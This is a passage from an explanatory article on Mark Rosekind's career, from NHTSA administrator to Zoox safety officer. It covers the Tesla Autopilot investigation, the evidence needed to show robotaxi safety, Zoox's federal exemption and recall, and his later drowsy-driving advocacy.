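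Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, asked the Transportation Department in January 2022 to stop using the 94% figure. She objected that it blamed drivers and distracted from the responsibilities of everyone else, including road designers, carmakers and regulators. An objection more damaging to the case for automation is that a computer that replaces the driver can make errors of its own. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, as Claims Journal reports. The survey also counts only failures. By Rosekind's own figure, Americans have about 6.5 million crashes a year over roughly three trillion miles of driving, or about one every half a million miles, and a computer also has to match people on the miles they drive without crashing.

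In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, estimated how many of the survey's crashes automation would prevent. They concluded that only about a third resulted purely from mistakes in perceiving the road or from a driver incapacitated by, for example, alcohol or sleep. A computer that had better sensors and never tired would avoid those. Many of the rest involved choices, such as speeding, that a computer might repeat if its makers put passengers' convenience first. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that developers would program their cars to obey the law, and that on the institute's own numbers this would raise the share of crashes prevented to 72%.

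The reply is reasonable about speeding, but it still assumes that the computer will carry out its instructions perfectly. The crash records of driverless cars give defenders a better argument, because they reflect the computer's mistakes as well as the human mistakes it avoids. In Waymo's comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Rosekind did not have such evidence in 2016. The 94% figure showed that there was much to gain from better driving, but not how much of that gain a computer would deliver. He was more cautious about timing, and expected automated vehicles to take another 20 to 30 years to become widely available.

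### The Tesla investigation

Joshua Brown died on 7 May 2016 when his Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The crash raised a problem familiar to a regulator with Rosekind's background, which is that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do.

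NHTSA opened an investigation that June and closed it on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, without finding a defect. It concluded that the emergency braking systems of the time could not reliably respond to a vehicle crossing the car's path, so the car's failure to brake was not abnormal. The truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. The investigators noted that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot, had warned them to stay attentive, and had since strengthened its response to drivers who kept their hands off the wheel.

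NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Randy Whitfield, a statistical consultant, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. He found that many of the cars had no recorded mileage from before installation, and that NHTSA had in effect counted those miles as zero, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage records, out of nearly 44,000, the rate had risen by 59%. His reanalysis showed that the 40% figure was unsound, but that subset may not represent the whole fleet, so the increase does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was, and the data recorded only whether a car had the feature, not whether the driver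 was using it.

In September 2017, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Tesla's design as a contributing factor, because Autopilot had let him disengage from driving for long periods and use it on a type of road Tesla had not intended it for. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The board considered pressure on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

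NHTSA had to decide whether the car had a defect that justified a recall, while the NTSB had to explain a crash and could criticize a design without proving it defective. Even so, NHTSA's decision is hard to reconcile with its own bulletin of four months earlier, which told manufacturers to plan for inattentive drivers. The agency accepted warnings and periodic checks as sufficient, although the driver had ignored them. It later moved closer to the NTSB's view. In December 2023, after another NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

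## Zoox, 2017–2022, and what followed

Zoox announced on 3 April 2017 that it had hired Rosekind as chief safety innovation officer, less than three months after he left NHTSA. Zoox was then a start-up in Menlo Park, California, with a few hundred employees, and had said little in public about its plans.

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, objected the next day. John Simpson, who ran its privacy project, accused Rosekind of "shopping his resume to potential future employers in the robot car industry" while NHTSA was drafting the 2016 federal policy. In *Consumer Group Calls Foul After Former Highway Safety Chief Joins Self-Driving Car*, the group said it wanted the Senate to reject any future head of NHTSA who would not promise to stay out of the car industry for at least seven years. It also disliked the policy, which asked companies for voluntary safety assessments instead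 of the binding standards consumer advocates had called for.

Simpson offered no evidence that Rosekind had been job-hunting in 2016. Zoox replied that it had been one of thousands of participants in an open discussion of the policy, and that it had hired Rosekind to save lives. It did not answer the charge directly. Reporters could not immediately reach Rosekind.

The timing proves little, since ten weeks is long enough to find a job from scratch. The charge is also hard to square with the 2016 policy, which raised the idea of government approval before sale. An official hoping to work for a robotaxi company had little reason to raise it. Neither point shows when he first spoke to an employer.

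Federal law did not forbid the move. It bars officials from working on a particular matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. It also stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, and the ethics pledge for Obama's appointees extended that to two years. Neither rule prevented a former administrator from advising a company behind the scenes.

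Simpson's broader complaint, that regulators should not go to work for the companies they regulated, was better supported. Fortune's *This Secretive Self-Driving Car Startup Has Hired Obama's Top Safety Regulator* (2017) reports that General Motors had hired Paul Hemmersbaugh, formerly NHTSA's chief counsel, that January. He had signed the agency's letter to Google and was listed on his résumé as the principal author of the 2016 policy. His predecessor had gone to the electric-car company Faraday Future, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had hired several former senior NHTSA officials. Officials who expect to work in an industry may treat it leniently without breaking any rule, which is very hard to detect in a single career.

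### The vehicle and its safety reports

Zoox showed its vehicle in December 2020, the year Amazon bought the company. The vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and it seats four passengers in two facing pairs. All four wheels steer, and it drives equally well in either direction. Its lights switch between white and red depending on which end is in front.

Zoox's first safety report, in 2018, dealt mostly with its safety philosophy and its test fleet of converted Toyota Highlanders. The second (Zoox, 2021), which opens with a letter from Rosekind, describes the new vehicle, and much of it covers what happens when a part breaks. Wherever possible, Zoox wanted the vehicle to be "fail-operational", meaning that it keeps working after a failure, rather than fail-safe, meaning that it stops without doing harm. The vehicle has two main batteries and two motors, and either battery can power either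 motor. If the steering fails at one end, the wheels at the other end can steer. Either of two electronic units can run the brakes alone, and a separately managed parking brake can stop the vehicle if both fail. If both main batteries fail, two 12-volt packs supply enough power to pull over, switch on the hazard lights and open the doors.

A monitoring system also checks the sensors. If dirt or damage degrades one, the system can try to clean it, slow or stop the vehicle, or restrict the vehicle to one direction of travel so that the sensor matters less.

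The facing seats made crash protection harder. An ordinary car's front airbags deploy from the steering wheel and dashboard, which this cabin lacks. Zoox's frontal airbags drop from the ceiling, and a horseshoe-shaped curtain airbag gives them a firm surface to press against. The vehicle will not set off until every passenger has buckled up. A sensor in the seat detects the passenger, a switch detects the closed buckle, and an infrared camera checks that the chest strap is not behind the passenger's back.

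Zoox judged all four seats by the criteria for five stars in NHTSA's crash-test ratings, although the ratings have less demanding requirements for rear seats than for front ones. Rosekind had spent two years at NHTSA trying to update the ratings program, and he told the Association for Psychological Science that failing to finish was his biggest disappointment at the agency.

These are sensible features, but the report has few results. Zoox claimed shorter stopping distances but gave no numbers, and it published no crash-test scores. The most specific performance figure is that the vehicle stays within a few centimeters of its planned path. Zoox worded its claims carefully, calling the absence of any single point of failure a "design objective", and Rosekind wrote that the company "intended" to provide five-star protection. But Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle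 safety* (2021) states flatly that there is no single point of failure, and Amazon listed five-star protection among the vehicle's features.

In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The 2021 report falls well short of one because Zoox left the driving software to later reports. In his letter, Rosekind still based his argument for automation on human error. He wrote that 94% of crashes "are caused by" human choice or error, a stronger claim than the survey behind the figure supports.

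### Airlines as the model

In a 2022 Siemens podcast interview, *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*, Rosekind argued that for most of a century the car industry had accepted that crashes would happen and concentrated on helping people survive them, while he wanted to prevent them. The history is less one-sided than he made it, since antilock brakes and stability control also prevent crashes. In the second part of the interview, he gave the example of children playing beside a row of parked cars. A vehicle that slows down and moves over by six inches or a foot before any ball appears has more time to stop if a child runs out. The example explains why precise steering and strong brakes count as safety equipment.

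He took aviation as his model and said that US commercial aviation had gone 12 years without a fatality. That is wrong, and he had reason to know it, because he had voted on the cause of the 2013 crash of UPS Flight 1354, which killed two pilots. A passenger on a Southwest Airlines flight also died in 2018 after an engine broke apart. Before that death, US passenger airlines had still gone about nine years without an accidental death, a far better record than that of road traffic.

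Rosekind's explanation was that carmakers use safety as a selling point and airlines do not. New cars carry star ratings on their window stickers, but passengers do not check an airliner's safety rating before boarding. He wanted one level of safety for everyone, and pointed to the agreement that made automatic emergency braking standard.

Cooperation is only part of the explanation, because the FAA's approval of new aircraft designs also limits how far manufacturers can economize on safety. Zoox also competed on safety. It advertised features that other cars lacked, and Rosekind described its in-house simulation and maps as an advantage.

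### "How safe is safe enough?"

When the interviewer asked how Zoox would know its vehicle was safe enough, Rosekind replied that nobody had answered that question for ordinary driving in 100 years. About 38,680 people died on US roads in 2020. He thought it "kind of naive" to expect that the right metrics, methods or data already existed for a new technology.

He was right that the United States has never set an acceptable number of road deaths. But individual drivers have to meet standards, including a driving test, a limit on alcohol and the traffic laws. The test can be short because examiners can assume that drivers have ordinary human abilities. Someone who can park and obey signals can almost certainly recognize a burning building, but software's ability to recognize one has to be shown separately.

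Researchers can compare a computer with human drivers without first agreeing on an acceptable number of deaths, but collecting enough evidence is difficult. In 2020 Americans drove about 2.9 trillion miles, with roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. That chance falls below 5% when *rn* reaches 3, or after about 225 million miles. Each vehicle would have to drive more than two million miles in a fleet of 100, or 90,000 miles in a fleet of 2,500. Less serious crashes are more common, so they would allow a comparison sooner. In either case, the human figures should come from the same kinds of roads and weather, because a robotaxi that stays on slow city streets ought to have fewer deaths per mile than the national average.

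Software also differs from people in that every vehicle running the same program shares its flaws, while one driver's misjudgment stays with that driver. The lack of a standard for human driving therefore does not justify having none for a new system. A reasonable standard would require the system to do at least as well as human drivers in the same conditions, and would let the fleet grow as the evidence came in.

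Rosekind said of automated vehicles' benefits that "we still have to prove it". He would have made "how safe is safe enough" the first topic at a meeting of companies and regulators. He expected simulation to become the main way of testing, because engineers can run thousands of variations on a rare event, but he acknowledged that they would still have to work out how many simulated miles are worth one real mile.

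### The forecast and 2026

Around 2019, Rosekind forecast that automated vehicles would take 20 to 30 years to become widely available, which would mean the 2040s. In 2022 he added that even in 2050 some people would still be driving with their hands on the wheel, alongside fully automated vehicles. Aicha Evans, Zoox's chief executive, was about as cautious on the podcast Masters of Scale, putting routine robotaxi use "maybe a decade from now, or maybe two".

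By 2026 driverless taxis were common in parts of several US cities. Waymo had thousands of cars and Zoox only about a hundred, in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles. The forecast of 20 to 30 years may prove too long if "widely available" means that people in most big cities can order a ride, but it still looks reasonable if the phrase means that most Americans can rely on such vehicles wherever they live.

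### Self-certification, exemption and recall

Rosekind left Zoox in 2022. For his last two years at the company, he was also a Distinguished Policy Scholar at Johns Hopkins University's school of public health, according to AASM.

On 30 June of that year, Zoox certified that its vehicle met every applicable federal safety standard, without an exemption. In September, NHTSA ordered the company to explain how. Zoox (2022) replied in November that it had used NHTSA's published tests exactly as written for 20 standards and with minor adjustments for four. For three more, it had devised its own procedures for applying the controls.

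The company's legal argument had two parts. The first relied on NHTSA's statement in December 2020 that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care could certify a vehicle even if the agency's own test could not be run on it. This removed the obstacle of missing tests, which NHTSA had raised in its letter to Google. The second part dealt with wording that assumes a human driver, which Zoox proposed to read according to its safety purpose. It cited a January 2016 letter, from Rosekind's time at NHTSA, in which the agency accepted that a vehicle could press its own brake where a standard required the brake "to be depressed".

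That precedent is less helpful than it looks because the braking standard, unlike the phrase, mentions a foot, and NHTSA had held Google to that wording. The agency also asked Zoox about the turn-signal requirements it had raised with Google.

The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA exempted the existing vehicles for demonstration use and closed its inquiry without ruling in Zoox's favor. Zoox agreed to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles met the federal standards.

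Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on 29 July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Zoox can charge for rides where state and local authorities agree, but it cannot sell the vehicles to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption.

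The agency found the vehicle at least as safe as one that met the waived standards. But those standards cover equipment, and NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The exemption did not settle whether it would, a question Zoox had also postponed in 2021.

That same month, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. Backup batteries and brakes don't help with this fault, because a vehicle can be in perfect working order and still drive toward a fire. In July, before the recall, Morrison had told developers to fix "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Rosekind had called first responders a very high priority for Zoox in 2022, though he spoke mainly about how they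 would deal with a vehicle that had no driver, for instance by talking to remote staff through its speakers.

### Back to drowsy driving

Since leaving Zoox, Rosekind has returned to working on sleep. He co-authored *Drowsy driving prevention* (Dzierzewski, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), a National Sleep Foundation position statement that lists him as independent. He also moderated a panel on the subject for the foundation in November 2025.

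On 27 October 2026, the National Sleep Foundation (2026), whose board Rosekind now chairs, announced a larger Drowsy Driving Forum for 29 October at the National Press Club in Washington. Rosekind was to moderate. FleetOwner's *NHTSA, NTSB leaders headline Drowsy Driving Forum in Washington* (2026) lists Morrison and NTSB member Thomas Chapman among the speakers. The foundation released a report on drowsy driving on 29 October, but EconoTimes' *NSF Estimates 61% of U.S. Adult Drivers Have Driven While Drowsy* (2026) covers its findings without mentioning the forum or quoting Rosekind.

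The findings suggest that drivers are unsure about technical remedies. Of the respondents, 34% supported requiring alertness monitors in new vehicles, 27% opposed it and 38% were undecided. Most worried about privacy, and only 18% would pay more for a car with such a system. The foundation had promised results from a 2026 survey, but the report's appendix lists only surveys from 2024 and 2025.

Rosekind gave his own view of these monitors in the National Sleep Foundation's *A Sleep Health and Safety Conversation with Mark R. Rosekind, PhD*, published ahead of its 2026 campaign. Before carmakers put them on public roads, he wanted data on how reliably they detect drowsiness and how often they raise false alarms. He said designers also need to find a warning that does not startle the driver and decide what a drowsy driver should do next. He favored starting with a voluntary agreement and moving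 to a binding rule, as had happened with automatic emergency braking. He shared the concern that drivers might treat a monitor as permission to keep driving until the alarm sounds.
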